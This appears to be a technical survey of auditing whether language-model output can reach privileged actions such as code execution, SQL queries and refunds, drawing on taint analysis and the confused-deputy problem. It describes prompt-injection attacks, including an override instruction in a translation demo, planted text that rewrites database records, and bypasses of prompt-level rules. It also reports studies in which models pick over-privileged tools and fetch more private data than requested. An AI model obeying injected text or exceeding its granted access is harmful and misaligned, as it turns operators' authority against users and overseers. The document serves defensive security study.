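# Whether Model-Generated Text Can Reach Privileged Actions in Deployed Systems

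## How a model's text becomes an action

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Many programs run that output as code, send it to a database as a query, show it on a web page, or read the name of a function from it and run that function. A reachability audit examines whether a model's text can reach a privileged action, by which path and under which conditions. An action is privileged when its effect requires authority that the author of the untrusted text does not have, as when a stranger's email leads to a payment that only a shop may make. Most of the vocabulary comes from taint analysis, an older computer security technique for following untrusted data through ordinary programs.

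*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that fills the slots of a prompt template with values, sends the prompt to a model through an API (an interface that one program offers to another), and then stores the output, sends it somewhere or passes it to a tool. A slot can hold anything from a customer's name to a web page that nobody at the company has read, and the output can be the amount of a bank transfer.

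### From prompt to effect

The cycle starts with a template, a fixed text containing a placeholder that the program fills at run time. For example, a developer might write an instruction to answer customers politely and leave a placeholder for the customer's email. When an email arrives, the program inserts it and sends the whole text to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives fetching the weather, reading account details and issuing refunds for lost orders as examples of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain English and a schema that specifies its arguments and their types. The model receives these descriptions as text too, because OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the part of the prompt that carries the developer's standing instructions.

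The model then returns its output, which may be prose for a person to read or a tool call, structured output that names a function and its arguments. In OpenAI's example, a question about the weather in Paris produces a call to `get_weather` with "Paris" as the location. The call has not run yet, so no weather service has received a request.

Next, a parser extracts the usable part of the output. This is easy for a tool call, because the function name and arguments are in separate fields that the program only has to decode. Other programs search free prose for a block of code or a word such as "approve". Anthropic's *How tool use works* advises against this, saying that a developer who writes a text pattern to extract a decision from a model's answer should have used a tool call. Many programs do it anyway, so an audit must cover more than the official tool list.

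A dispatcher carries out the call. It is usually a short piece of code that compares the function name with the names it supports and runs the matching function. OpenAI's sample dispatcher supports two functions, `get_weather` and `send_email`. It passes the location to the first, or the address and message body to the second, and raises an error for any other name. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." But the dispatcher runs with the program's own passwords, keys and database rights, regardless of who wrote the text that led to the call.

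The program then adds the tool's result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model may respond with another tool call, and the loop continues until it responds without one. One email can therefore set off a long series of actions. Each result also becomes part of the prompt, so if a tool fetches a web page, the prompt then contains text written by that page's author alongside the developer's instructions.

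Real systems vary this cycle in ways that affect how text reaches an action. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer's program usually sees the call only after it has finished, so a guard in that program would run too late to stop it. Ready-made software can also run the loop. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a component that runs each tool as soon as the model calls it; Anthropic recommends a hand-written loop for developers who want a person to approve calls or want to run them only under certain conditions. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* documents a feature that lets the model write a JavaScript program that calls tools, so one answer can contain several calls and the logic that connects them. For some tools, the developer can set a policy that pauses this program until someone approves the call.

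### A support agent with five outlets

The running example is an invented support agent that reads a shop's customer emails. It can call `lookup_order(order_id)`, where `order_id` must be an integer, and `run_report(python_code)`, which runs in a container. It can also call `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`, which needs no approval for refunds of up to 50 pounds. The agent assigns each email a category and shows its draft reply as HTML in a staff dashboard.

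The agent's text has an effect in five places:

1. In `lookup_order`, the model writes an order number and the program fetches the record with that number.
2. In `run_report`, the model writes Python code and the program executes it inside the container, an environment that separates the code from the rest of the machine.
3. In `issue_refund`, the model writes an order number and an amount, and the shop pays. Up to 50 pounds, no employee looks at it first.
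4. For the category, the model writes a label and the program attaches it to the email.
5. For the draft reply, the model writes text and an employee's browser renders it as HTML, the markup language of web pages.

Only the first three are tool calls, so a developer who listed the agent's powers from its tool definitions would miss the category and the draft. The description omits what the container can connect to, whether `issue_refund` checks that the order belongs to the person who wrote in, and what the dashboard does to the HTML before displaying it.

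### Sources, sinks and guards

Researchers had formal models of how information flows through a program by the mid-1970s. The programming language Perl had a practical version by 1989, for scripts that run with more rights than the person who starts them. In this mode, which Perl's security manual calls taint mode, Perl marks every value that comes from outside the program, including command-line arguments, environment variables and the contents of files. It also marks any value computed from a marked one. If the program uses a marked value in a command that starts a shell or changes files or processes, Perl stops the program with an error.

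This is basic taint analysis, which marks data from a source and follows the mark through a program to see whether it reaches a sink. In the support agent, an analyst would mark the email's text and check whether the `amount` the payment code receives still carries the mark.

A *source* is the point where untrusted text enters the analysis, either as outside content in a prompt, such as the customer's email, or as the model's own output. A *sink* is an operation at the end of a path that has an effect outside the text, such as running code, querying a database or sending money, as `issue_refund` does. A *guard* is anything on the path meant to stop or limit unsafe values, such as a type check (the rule that `order_id` must be an integer), an allowlist (a list of permitted values), a sandbox or a human approval.

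Analysts can follow the mark while a program runs or work from its source code. TaintCheck, which James Newsome and Dawn Song built in 2005 according to *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016), follows the mark while the program runs in an emulator. CodeQL, the engine behind GitHub's code scanning, works from source code. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) give a four-line example of what CodeQL reports. A function receives a parameter, reads a process number from it, joins that number into a shell command and passes the command to `exec`, which runs it. CodeQL follows the value through each step and raises an alert, because whoever controls the parameter can write part of the command. Cao and colleagues use "guard" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean a validity check in the code. The wider definition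 suits systems that include a model, where the guard may be a container or an employee.

Perl's rules also show the limits of marking values. According to the Perl manual, tainting is meant "to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought". A programmer removes the mark by matching the value against a pattern and keeping the part that matched. Perl does not examine the pattern, so one that accepts every string clears the mark as well as a strict one does. The mark records where a value came from, and its removal shows only that the value passed some check.

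Perl also leaves a string unmarked when a marked value merely selects it from two fixed strings. That is sensible for many scripts, because an outsider cannot insert a shell command through a choice between two harmless words, but it becomes a problem once a model is involved. The support agent's category is such a choice, assuming the shop has a fixed list of categories. The label need not contain any phrase from the email, yet the email determines which label is chosen. In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues count this as a flow: text reaches the output if the output copies or transforms it, or if the text determines a decision. Their rule is better for an audit, since a decision can release money just as a copied string can.

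### Prompt injection and the model as a source

When ordinary taint analysis cannot read a function's code, it relies on a dataflow summary, a statement of which inputs can influence the function's output. Someone can write a summary for a library function that joins two strings, but a call to a model has no program text from which to derive one. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that two widely used code scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, treat a model's output as opaque and never mark it as a source. The scanners' results therefore omit any path that runs through the model.

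At first, it may have seemed harmless to treat a model's answer as part of the program, since the developer had written the prompt. Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow the text's author instead of the operator or user, undermined that assumption. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted a demonstration. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt. GPT-3 produced the taunt, and did so again when the prompt included a warning that the passage might contain such tricks.

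Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on programs that build database queries by joining strings. If one of the strings comes from an outsider, the outsider can write part of the query. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the value separately, so the database never reads the value as a command. Willison hoped that model providers would offer something similar, but by April 2023 he had added a note that doing so looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of language models of the time.

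Goodside's injection was *direct*, meaning that the attacker types the text into the program, as a visitor to a translation website could. An injection is *indirect* when it arrives inside content that the model reads, such as an instruction in an email that the support agent processes. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the person prompting the model was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a program fetches web pages, emails or files for its model, an attacker can write to the model without opening the program, and the victim is someone else. They argued that processing such text can amount to running arbitrary code, because the text can change what the application does and which tools it calls.

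Demonstrations on models from early 2023 supported the claim that whoever can put text into a model's prompt may influence its output. Some used mock applications. In one, an email client with access to an address book, an incoming message led the model to read the address book and forward the message to the people in it. In another, the model saved part of an injected instruction to its memory. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the instruction took effect again. Other demonstrations used a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, with instructions hidden in comments in the code of a web page that the user had open. The mock tools returned prepared content and could not touch real systems, so those tests show that a model would issue the calls, but much less about what a deployed product would have allowed. Injections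 against a code-completion tool worked in small examples but did significantly worse inside larger applications. The claim about prompts has held up, but these results don't establish how often current models follow such instructions.

A model's output can itself be treated as untrusted. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reviews several studies of agents and database applications and concludes that models may become a new source of untrusted input for existing sinks. Shells, databases and file systems have been sinks for decades, but natural-language text can now end up in them.

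Xu, Cheng and colleagues describe a vulnerability in OpenClaw, a popular personal AI assistant, that lets text from an attacker become an action. The attacker sends a message containing a shell command, and the program places the message in the prompt. If the model turns the message into a call to the assistant's `exec` tool, the program starts a process with that command, which leaks the machine's password file. A scanner that stops tracing data at the model can't connect the message in the prompt to the tool call.

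Tool makers have begun to cover the first part of the path, from user input to the model's prompt. GitHub's announcement of CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026) describes a new check for JavaScript and TypeScript programs that treats the system prompt as a sink and looks for user-provided values flowing into it. In an audit of actions, the model call is also a source, because its output continues to the dispatcher. The analyst therefore has to connect the data flow into the model with the flow out of it.

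### Can the text get there, and can someone use that?

In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, again ranked prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* noted in the same breath that the number of recorded incidents is relatively low. The two facts are compatible. A path can exist for years before anyone tries it, and some paths lead nowhere an attacker would want to go. (Recorded incidents are also an imperfect count, since a victim has to notice and then tell someone.)

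An audit has to determine separately whether a model's text can reach a sink and whether an attacker can exploit the path. A sink is *reachable* when analysis finds a path to it from a source, whether or not anyone has used the path. A path is *exploitable* when an attacker with stated access can use it to cause harm in the deployed system. The evidence for reachability is in the prompt template, the model's behaviour and the code behind it. Exploitability also depends on facts that a code scanner can't detect, such as who can email the shop, which passwords are inside the container, and whether anyone would notice forty refunds of 49 pounds in one afternoon.

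## Which actions count as privileged

To find privileged actions, an auditor has to compare the authority behind each action with the authority of whoever wrote the text that led to it. Function names aren't enough, because the same call can be privileged in one case and not in another. Suppose a shop manager asks the support agent to refund 40 pounds on an order, and the model calls `issue_refund`. The manager could have made that payment herself. If a stranger's email leads to the same call with the same arguments, the agent uses the shop's authority to make a payment the stranger had no authority to make.

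### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into executable code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff had given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so it could record usage statistics, but the company's billing records were also there. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write to that directory.

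*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the case to four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. None of them requires a bug. Hardy says the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it and became wrong only when the compiler received its extra right.

Checking the file name would not have been enough. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some people had legitimate access to the compiler's own directory. A rule against writing to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The compiler had "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the customer's, and no way to specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.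 Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

In the support agent, the dispatcher is in the compiler's position. It holds the shop's keys and receives an order number instead of a file name. But more parties are involved than at Tymshare. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the systems behind the tools. An email inbox is one of those systems, and the agent has permission to read it even though strangers can write to it. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep separate records of who passed authority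 to whom and where each piece of content came from, and argue that every tool call should be checked against both.

The second record matters when the user is fully authorised. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy by comparing the agent's permissions with the user's. In its example, an employee without access to the HR database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, runs the query. But if the head of HR asks for a summary of her inbox, and a stranger's email makes the agent send him the salaries, this comparison reveals no gap, because she is allowed to see the data. An audit has to compare the agent's permissions with those of the email's author.

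### Kinds of sink

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) reviewed the classic weaknesses of web applications and concluded that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that trusts its input too much, rather than creating the flaw itself.

Code and shell commands are the broadest sink, because whoever writes the code can do whatever the process running it can do. Some interpreters are easy to overlook, such as template engines, which fill in the variable parts of a web page. One application that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian discuss passed the model's answer to an engine that treated it as a template and evaluated the expressions in it, which was enough to run operating system commands.

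A database receives either a whole query from the model or a single value, such as an order number. Reading a file can disclose secrets and writing to one can destroy records, but the effect of a write also depends on which program later opens the file. File access can also be indirect, as when an XML document contains a reference to a local file and a badly configured parser reads that file and inserts its contents.

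Network requests can send data out or reach machines that the attacker can't contact directly. If a browser renders the model's output as HTML, a script in that output may run with the reader's login session, so a script in the support agent's draft reply could act with an employee's rights.

Business tools can also perform privileged actions. The makers of a code scanner can put `exec` on a list of dangerous functions because it starts a process in every program, but `issue_refund` exists in only one shop and is on no such list. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public chatbot that extracted an order number from a customer's message and looked up the order without checking whether it belonged to the person asking. Order numbers followed a predictable pattern, so outsiders could obtain other customers' email and delivery addresses even though the lookup received a valid argument and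 worked as its programmer intended.

An auditor therefore needs another way to grade such tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) sorts them by whether an action can be undone, whether outsiders will notice it and whether it transfers anything of value. Sending email, deleting files and moving money are in the highest tier, and reading is in the lowest. That works for some assistants but would have put the order lookup in the lowest tier. Surapani and colleagues require authorization for reads as well, which is the safer rule for an audit.

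### The same call with different authority

An auditor can tell from the kind of sink what could happen in principle, but the actual consequences depend on the credentials, database role and network position the call runs with. Four calls from the support agent and similar systems illustrate this.

| Call | Little authority behind it | Much authority behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `run_report` runs Python code | The container has no network access and holds one day's sales figures | The container holds a key to the shop's cloud account |
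| A query reads the orders table | The database role can read only the sender's orders | A shared account can read every table |
| A tool fetches a web address | The machine can connect only to the public web | The machine can also connect to internal admin pages |
| `issue_refund` pays 40 pounds | The payment service refunds only the sender's own order, to the original card | The payment service refunds any order, to any account |

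Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian demonstrated the effect of network position with TicketOracle, a test application whose chatbot answers questions about concerts. The model has one tool, which fetches a web address and returns the contents. The server also runs an administrative interface that accepts connections only from the server itself, and the tool can reach it because it runs there. Requesting a concert's details is harmless, but the same tool can list users' records or delete a user by requesting an administrative address. In one of the five attack scenarios, the request returns an empty page but still deletes a user, so a tool that appears only to read can also write. The seven models they tested differed greatly in susceptibility, although the tool had the same network access with each.

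Database roles produce a similar gap. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) examined six systems that answer questions by querying databases, including Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent. In many deployments, such an agent connects through one shared account that can read far more than most of its users can. The database doesn't receive the user's identity, so it can't apply rules for individual users. Someone without access to a table of taxpayers can ask for a data dictionary with sample rows and receive personal records. Wang and colleagues ran 3,075 tests covering eight weaknesses, and found this one in at least three of the six systems.

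### When running the model's SQL is the purpose

Applications built to run model-written SQL, the standard language for database queries, are a hard case for any definition of privilege. Model text reaches the database by design in these applications, so their developers learn nothing new from a report that it does.

The cases can be separated by comparing what the model can do for a user with what that user is already allowed to do. An analyst who may run any query on a sales database gets no new access when a model writes the query for her. But if a public job site's chatbot can read other users' phone numbers, any visitor could use it to get data they aren't otherwise allowed to see.

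Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues built such a job site for *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*. Its chatbot's database connection could access all tables and run any type of SQL statement. With the default prompt of LangChain, a popular framework for building on language models, the chatbot ran whatever a visitor requested, including a command to delete the users table. Each of these attacks succeeded in all 20 repetitions. The researchers then added rules to the prompt against changing data or reading other people's records, and found wordings that got around them. They also planted text in a job posting. When another user asked a question, the chatbot read the posting and replaced a victim's email address in the database, which could let the attacker take over the account.

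The seven models in the study, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023, so the success rates are out of date. Five were reliable enough to run both chatbot designs. The planted text changed the email address on all five, though on two the attack either showed in the answer or got stuck in a loop. Two hired security analysts also attacked five real open-source applications, installed locally, and succeeded against every one. The application dataherald resisted best because its code blocked any query that would write to the database. The only attack that worked against it targeted the content of the chatbot's answers.

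A query that lists all users is well formed, and an administrator may run it routinely. It does harm on the job site because the chatbot's database role allows it for everybody. If that role could read only job postings, the database would have rejected any query for the user list. In ordinary SQL injection, an outsider's string breaks into a programmer's query, but here the model writes the whole statement, so Pedro and colleagues rejected conventional SQL sanitization tools. They considered database roles as a defence but left them out of their toolkit because an administrator has to set them in the database, which a framework can't do. They do advise developers to give the model the lowest privileges it needs.

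Describing a role in the prompt is a much weaker safeguard than enforcing it in the database, because the database applies the role's limits even if the model doesn't follow them. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tests whether newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stay within a role's limits when given a description of the role and its policy along with the question.

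So the flaw usually, but not always, lies in the role. Planted text can make the chatbot report that there are no jobs even if the chatbot can only read the postings. Queries that the rules allow individually can also reveal a secret when combined. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, and then for the total without the North. Because the North has only one taxpayer, the difference between the two totals is what that taxpayer paid.

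Matching the role to the user also doesn't help when the user is entitled to the data but someone else wrote the instruction. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tested five models in a system where an adversary writes into a text field of a public table. When a user asks an innocent question about a colleague, the SQL agent reads the field and finds a planted instruction to fetch employees' social security numbers. If the user is an HR manager who is allowed to see those numbers, her role will permit the query.

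### Reading a tool's powers from its code

The model chooses tools by their descriptions, and a hurried auditor may rely on them too, but a typical agent doesn't check that a description matches the code. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `get_weather` tool that returns a forecast, as described, but also reads a file of credentials and sends them to an outside server. The paper's program, also called ACaM, determines what a tool can do from its source code and ignores the description.

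A second example shows why the analysis examines the whole agent. The tool `get_news` takes an access key from the program's settings, stores it in a shared dictionary and uses it to log in to a news service. The tool `sync_prefs` sends the shared dictionary to a server that stores preferences. Each tool roughly matches its description, but together they send the key to a server that doesn't need it.

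ACaM first divides the code into components, such as tools and the agent's control loop, and the channels between them, such as files, network calls and shared variables. It labels each channel as public, internal or secret. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, then follows the labelled data and records facts, for instance that `get_news` reads a secret. From these facts ACaM fills in 19 properties for each component, including whether it runs generated code, writes files or sends secrets outside. Most follow directly from the code, but others depend on what the code means. For example, static analysis can't distinguish a branch on a user's role, which may be a permission check, from a branch on the user's language, which is not. ACaM uses a language model for those properties, but the model can't change anything static analysis has already established. A last pass resolves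 the properties that depend on other components. For example, `sync_prefs` leaks a secret only if another tool has put one in the dictionary, as `get_news` has done.

Santra and colleagues compared ACaM's properties with their own annotations of 24 agents, ten real and 14 variants with planted leaks. ACaM reached a macro-F1 of 98.3%, which penalises both missed and false findings. Static analysis alone reached 93.4%. Language models without static analysis reached 81.4%, even with the best of 12 configurations chosen for each agent. For reconstructing the planted leaks from start to finish, ACaM scored 0.980 out of 1, compared with 0.903 for the best language model baseline and at most 0.342 for conventional scanners. The same team planted the leaks and designed the tool, so the results on unmodified agents are more informative about real use.

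In 43 such agents, ACaM found 123 critical paths, 107 to code execution and 16 to exposed secrets. Santra and colleagues confirmed by hand that each exists in the code. They used a separate model-based checker for about 1,800 less severe paths, which is weaker evidence. They also built exploits for ten findings. All ten worked with a small model that had little safety training, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 after more careful wording. They didn't try stronger models. Two of the exploits would work with any model, because the agent runs code from a tampered file at startup, before the model makes a decision.

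ACaM analyses Python source and leaves out remote services and compiled components whose code it can't read. It also measures only power, which is one part of privilege. It could show that `issue_refund` contacts the payment service, but not who can email the shop or which requests the service will accept with the shop's key.

### Showing an agent fewer tools

Once an auditor knows which tools are powerful, the obvious remedy is least privilege, which means giving a component only the authority its task requires. Models don't reliably follow this principle when they choose their own tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. Six of the models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios.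 GPT-5.2 did so in less than 10%, but it used powerful tools more often when ordinary tools returned temporary errors. It chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

The reasons models choose overly broad tools can be mundane. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models prefer tools with fewer required arguments, and treat a request about several items as grounds for using a tool that covers everything. Similarly, in *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that all seven models they tested retrieved more private data than the user's request authorised. The excess grew more slowly than the number of available tools, so halving the tool list would probably remove less than half of it.

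Labelling tools with their privilege level helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models with a privilege level and a cost added to each tool's description. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager, either through the normal HR system or with master credentials for every company directory. The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed the use of those tools until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. When agents were also instructed to prefer low privilege, the best configuration completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Parkinson and colleagues present labels as a complement to enforcement, since a model can ignore a label.

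A stricter approach hides powerful tools from the model by default. Iyer and Babu treat each visible tool as temporary authority, so their method shows a risky tool only when the task needs it and a trusted step has recorded permission, such as a confirmed recipient for an email. In a simulated library of 100 tools, their method reduced the number of risky tools visible at each step from 26 to an average of 0.18, and every task could still be completed. In tests with seven real models, planted instructions triggered the targeted call in 25% of trials under a filter that considered usefulness but not risk, and in none under their method. The 25% rate was the same for every model and matches the share of tasks that Iyer and Babu built with a dangerous shortcut, so it reflects the benchmark more than the models. The protection also depends on where the record of permission comes from, and it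 fails if the text of an email can mark its own recipient as confirmed.

Which actions count as privileged also depends on who controls which tools are loaded. In *Parallax* (2026), the agent starts with a single tool for loading others and loads only the groups a task requires, so an attacker can abuse only the tools that are loaded. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examines a coding agent that can search for further tools and load them itself, and concludes that these "add convenience, not reach", because the agent could get to their effects anyway. The second approach is the right one for an audit, because a tool that isn't loaded is out of reach only if something other than the model decides when to load it and the dispatcher refuses calls to it until then.

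Restricting which tools a model can call still leaves it to choose the arguments. *ToolFence* (2026) calls it within-tool hijacking when a permitted tool receives a value chosen by the attacker. For example, a shop could hide `issue_refund` from the model until the shop's own code has matched an email's sender to an order. If that customer had a legitimate complaint about a £5 item, their email could still influence whether the model enters 5 or 50 as the refund amount.

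## Whether untrusted input survives the model

If a customer's email can change a refund from 5 pounds to 50, information from the email passes through the model into the `amount` argument. An auditor reading the shop's code can see that the email goes into the prompt and the amount comes out of the model, but the code doesn't show how the amount depends on the email.

### A function without a summary

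Researchers have already built dataflow summaries for other places where data passes through code that analysts can't read, including where it enters web servers, moves between the components of an Android app or crosses from one programming language into another. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, point out that these summaries work because the interfaces are fixed. The analyst knows the structure of the input and output, and the same input always gives the same result, but neither is true of a model call.

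What happens to an input also depends on the prompt around it. Suppose a prompt template has a placeholder for a customer's question. The model might be instructed to translate the question into French, which keeps its whole meaning, to rate the customer's mood from 1 to 5, which reduces the question to a digit, or to write Python code that answers it, which turns it into a program. No single summary covers all three cases, so an analyst needs one for each callsite (a place in the code where the program calls the model).

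Xu and colleagues write such a call as

o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ])

where T is the prompt template, p₁ to pₙ are the values in its placeholders, M is the model and o is its output. The missing summary would state, for each pᵢ, whether it can affect o.

Without that summary, an analyst can only make the crude assumption that every placeholder affects the output or that none does. The first is hard to refute, because in a language model "every input can influence the output to some extent" (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025, *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*). CodeQL and Semgrep in effect make the second.

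Xu and colleagues compared methods on 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database. Human reviewers judged that an attacker who controlled the placeholder could influence the operation in 110 of the pairs. Assuming that the attacker always has influence raises 243 false alarms on these pairs, and assuming that the attacker never does misses all 110 real cases.

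### Labelling what the model does with each input

Xu and colleagues propose PRISM, a method that replaces the two crude answers with a separate answer for each placeholder. It treats the model as a black box and compares its input with its output. A language model first reads a program's source code, finds the callsites and invents a plausible value for each placeholder. PRISM then sends the completed prompt to a model, and further models label how each placeholder relates to the output.

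The labels combine two dimensions. One is how much of the input remains in the output, on a scale of five levels.

| Level | What remains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The wording | "GDP of France" appears unchanged in the answer |
| 3 | The meaning | "Fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| 2 | The main points | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
| 1 | A signal | A product review becomes the score "4" |
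| 0 | Nothing visible | A standing instruction leaves no trace in the answer |

The other dimension is the form of the output, which can be natural language, a structured format such as JSON, or something executable such as code, SQL or a shell command. Input that survives to the same degree has different consequences in different forms. A paraphrase of a customer's request that is harmless in a letter may return somebody else's records if it is written as a database query.

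The current version of the paper has 25 labels, which Xu and colleagues derived from these dimensions and a review of real examples. *Keyword Echo* means key terms survive while the text around them changes. *Content Expansion* means the model wrote new material based on the input, and *Binary Decision* means it reduced the input to yes or no. One placeholder can have several labels.

The non-reachable set, N, contains the few labels for inputs with no visible effect, such as when the model ignored the placeholder (*Ignored*) or declined the request (*Policy Refusal*). A placeholder p is reachable if its set of labels, L(p), contains at least one label outside N. "Reachable" here means that the input gets through to the model's output, not necessarily to a sink. The output is tainted if at least one placeholder is both tainted and reachable.

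### One call with three placeholders

Suppose the support agent's program builds a prompt that asks for Python code for `run_report`. The template has three placeholders:

- `question` holds a shop manager's question, "How many refunds did we pay each week in October?"
- `columns` holds the column names of the sales table.
- `latest_email` holds the most recent customer email, because the program adds it to every prompt.

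Of the three placeholders, only `latest_email` is untrusted. The model writes a short program that counts refunds by week. An analyst would label `question` *Code Snippet*, since the code answers the question, and `columns` *Keyword Echo*, since the column names appear in the code. Nothing from the email appears in the code, so `latest_email` would be *Ignored*. The rule treats the code as clean because both placeholders that reach it are trusted.

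Now the developer changes the template to request refunds "for the product in the customer's email". The email contains "garden hose", and the code filters the table for garden hoses. `latest_email` is now *Keyword Echo*, which lies outside N. This one reachable, untrusted placeholder taints the whole program, even though the manager's question and the column names are as trustworthy as before.

The rule therefore gives different answers for two prompts with the same three inputs, which neither crude assumption can do. However, the first answer depends on the email being ordinary. A hostile email could contain an instruction about the report, and the label *Ignored* does not indicate how the model would treat that instruction.

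### How much the labels help

Xu and colleagues applied the labels to 8,119 pairs of placeholders and outputs from real Python programs. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 between models from different developers and 0.72 between people and models. They estimated a 0.09% probability that the next example would show a behaviour without a label.

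Only 7.0% of the pairs were fully blocked, so an auditor who assumed that every input in this sample affected the output would disagree with the labels only that often. A second experiment, in which Xu and colleagues used the labels to shorten backward slices (lists of the program lines that can affect a given point), had a similar result. Of 295 files, 263 contained no placeholder that they could cut based on the labels. The average slice shrank by 23.1% in the 14 files where they removed anything, but by only 1.1% over all 295.

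The security results look much stronger. On the 353 pairs, PRISM reached an F1 score of 81.7%, where F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are correct. Assuming that everything propagates scored 47.5%, and a language model reading the code without the labels scored 62.8%. PRISM's result corresponds to about 7 missed cases and 39 false alarms. (The paper's text gives 17 of each, which doesn't fit its own results table.)

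The labels block little, and most of the improvement over 47.5% came from tracing the model's output through the code. The test also asked whether that output reached the dangerous operation, which PRISM checks in a second stage, where a language model reads the code. An earlier version of the paper, with 24 labels and the same number of pairs, also tested the labels alone. They removed 41 of the 353 pairs, two of them wrongly, and scored 51.2%.

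The propagation rates for individual labels mix the same two questions. The share of pairs that were real cases was 87.5% where the model wrote shell commands and zero where it wrote summaries. A summary can still carry an attacker's sentence. The zero means the sampled programs did not pass such summaries to a dangerous operation in a way an attacker could use.

Xu and colleagues also tested PRISM on six prompt injection flaws in OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose `exec` tool can run an attacker's command. One of the flaws let an attacker bypass an allowlist of commands. PRISM correctly classified each flaw before and after its repair, 12 cases in all. Before the repairs, all six were *Content Expansion*, because the model used the injected text to generate actions. Afterwards, five were *Ignored* and one was *Policy Refusal*.

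The test shows that the labels also work on TypeScript, the language OpenClaw is written in, and on reported attacks. But the test has only 12 cases, and the six flaws are the ones Xu and colleagues could still reproduce on the models they used. The labels after each repair describe how a model responded to one known attack, so a reworded attack could get a different response.

### When "Ignored" is wrong

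PRISM's guarantee depends on its labels being correct. If every label on a placeholder falls in N but the placeholder does affect the output, the rule marks the output as clean and removes the path from the audit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a stronger proof would need a formal description of the model, which nobody has. They offer the agreement figures instead, but labellers who agree may all have overlooked the same subtle influence.

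Of the 30 pairs labelled *Ignored* in the security test, 4 were real cases. Labels can overlap, so some of those four placeholders may have had a second label that kept them in the analysis. Still, the earlier version of the paper describes how such errors arise. A system prompt was labelled *Ignored* because none of its words appeared in the output, although it had shaped the style of the code the model wrote.

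The invented values are a bigger problem for an audit. The labelling model fills a placeholder with a realistic value, such as a typical customer question, whereas the reviewers of the 353 pairs had to imagine an attacker who fully controls it. An attacker may choose an input that the model normally ignores, because the program passes it along and nobody pays attention to it. *Policy Refusal* has the same weakness, since a refusal depends on the wording of the request and the model version.

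An auditor should therefore keep an untrusted placeholder in the analysis even if its label is *Ignored*, and use the labels to decide which callsites to examine first. A simpler remedy in the report example is to remove the email from the prompt if the model doesn't need it to count refunds, so that its wording can't affect the code.

### A decision that copies nothing

An output can depend on an email without containing any part of it, as the support agent's category label does. Suppose the shop changes its agent to prompt the model with "Is this customer entitled to a refund? Answer yes or no", and the program calls `issue_refund` if the model answers "yes". The answer carries at most one bit, but whoever wrote the email may have determined whether the shop pays.

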